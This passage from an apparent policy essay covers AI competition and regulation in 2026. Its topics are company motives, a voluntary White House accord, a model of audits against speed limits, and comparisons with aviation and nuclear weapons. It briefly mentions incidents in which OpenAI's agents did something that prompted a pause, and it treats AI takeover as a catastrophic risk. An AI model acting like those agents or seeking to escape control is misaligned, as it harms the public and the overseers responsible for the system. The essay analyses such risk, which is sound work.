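The employees' letter of July 2026 fits the two-company example better than the pauses do, because its signers wanted a way for everyone to slow down together and did not ask their own employers to slow down alone.

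Critics suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, but that commercial motives matter too. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the commentator thezvi replies that companies trying to exploit fear of AI would hardly discourage their own staff from talking about it. The content of a rule matters more than the companies' motives for supporting it. A limit on how fast the leading companies can move would do them some commercial harm, while expensive paperwork for every developer might help them keep newcomers out.

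### Laws and accords

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and goals, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

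Gan points out that audits also don't limit how fast companies develop AI, and each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but in his model they then offset part of the added safety by going faster. If every company had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the model's three rivals would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no computing power to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

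A law that requires audits, as in Illinois, binds companies that would not volunteer for them, but it doesn't slow the race unless it also limits how fast companies develop AI. Setting such a limit would probably take a national government, and Trump has refused. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Rendall and colleagues quote his statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The European Commission and 20 countries have adopted a declaration on controlling AI, according to 72news.ru, but a declaration doesn't oblige any company to slow down.

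### Wealth or fright

The timing of the summer pauses suggests that incidents caused them. OpenAI acted within weeks of learning what its agents had done, and neither the company nor its customers had become noticeably richer in that time. AI's importance to American voters also rose suddenly after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of the danger. According to figures that thezvi relays, it rose as much in one week as in the whole year before, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

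*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that disasters short of extinction will not deter companies, because the prize for winning remains. The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of that prediction. But none of them took a leading company out of the race, so a weaker form could still be right.

Wealth may have helped indirectly. A company with plenty of money can survive a two-week pause more easily than one that is about to run out, and people with secure incomes may worry more about distant dangers. Over several quiet years, spending on safety should keep rising with incomes if wealth is the cause, but fade if fright is. The events of 2026 are much better evidence for fright, though a few months are too short to show a wealth effect that would take decades.

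### Airliners and nuclear weapons

Rich societies have paid to make flying far safer than it was in the early decades of passenger jets. Airlines compete fiercely, but they must all follow the same safety rules, so a careful airline doesn't lose passengers to a reckless one. Crashes are also visible and small enough to learn from. Investigators can find the fault, and regulators can order every airline to fix it.

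Nuclear weapons are a much less encouraging case. The United States and the Soviet Union used their wealth to build tens of thousands of warheads because each feared falling behind. They later agreed to large cuts, but the remaining weapons could still kill a large part of humanity. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without a nuclear war have made societies complacent, so that states behave as if deterrence could never fail.

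AI has features of both cases. People can investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face as they would an air crash, but an AI takeover would be more like a nuclear war. Rich countries could still buy protection against a takeover, but they would have to agree on a common rule beforehand, without the accident that normally leads countries to adopt one.
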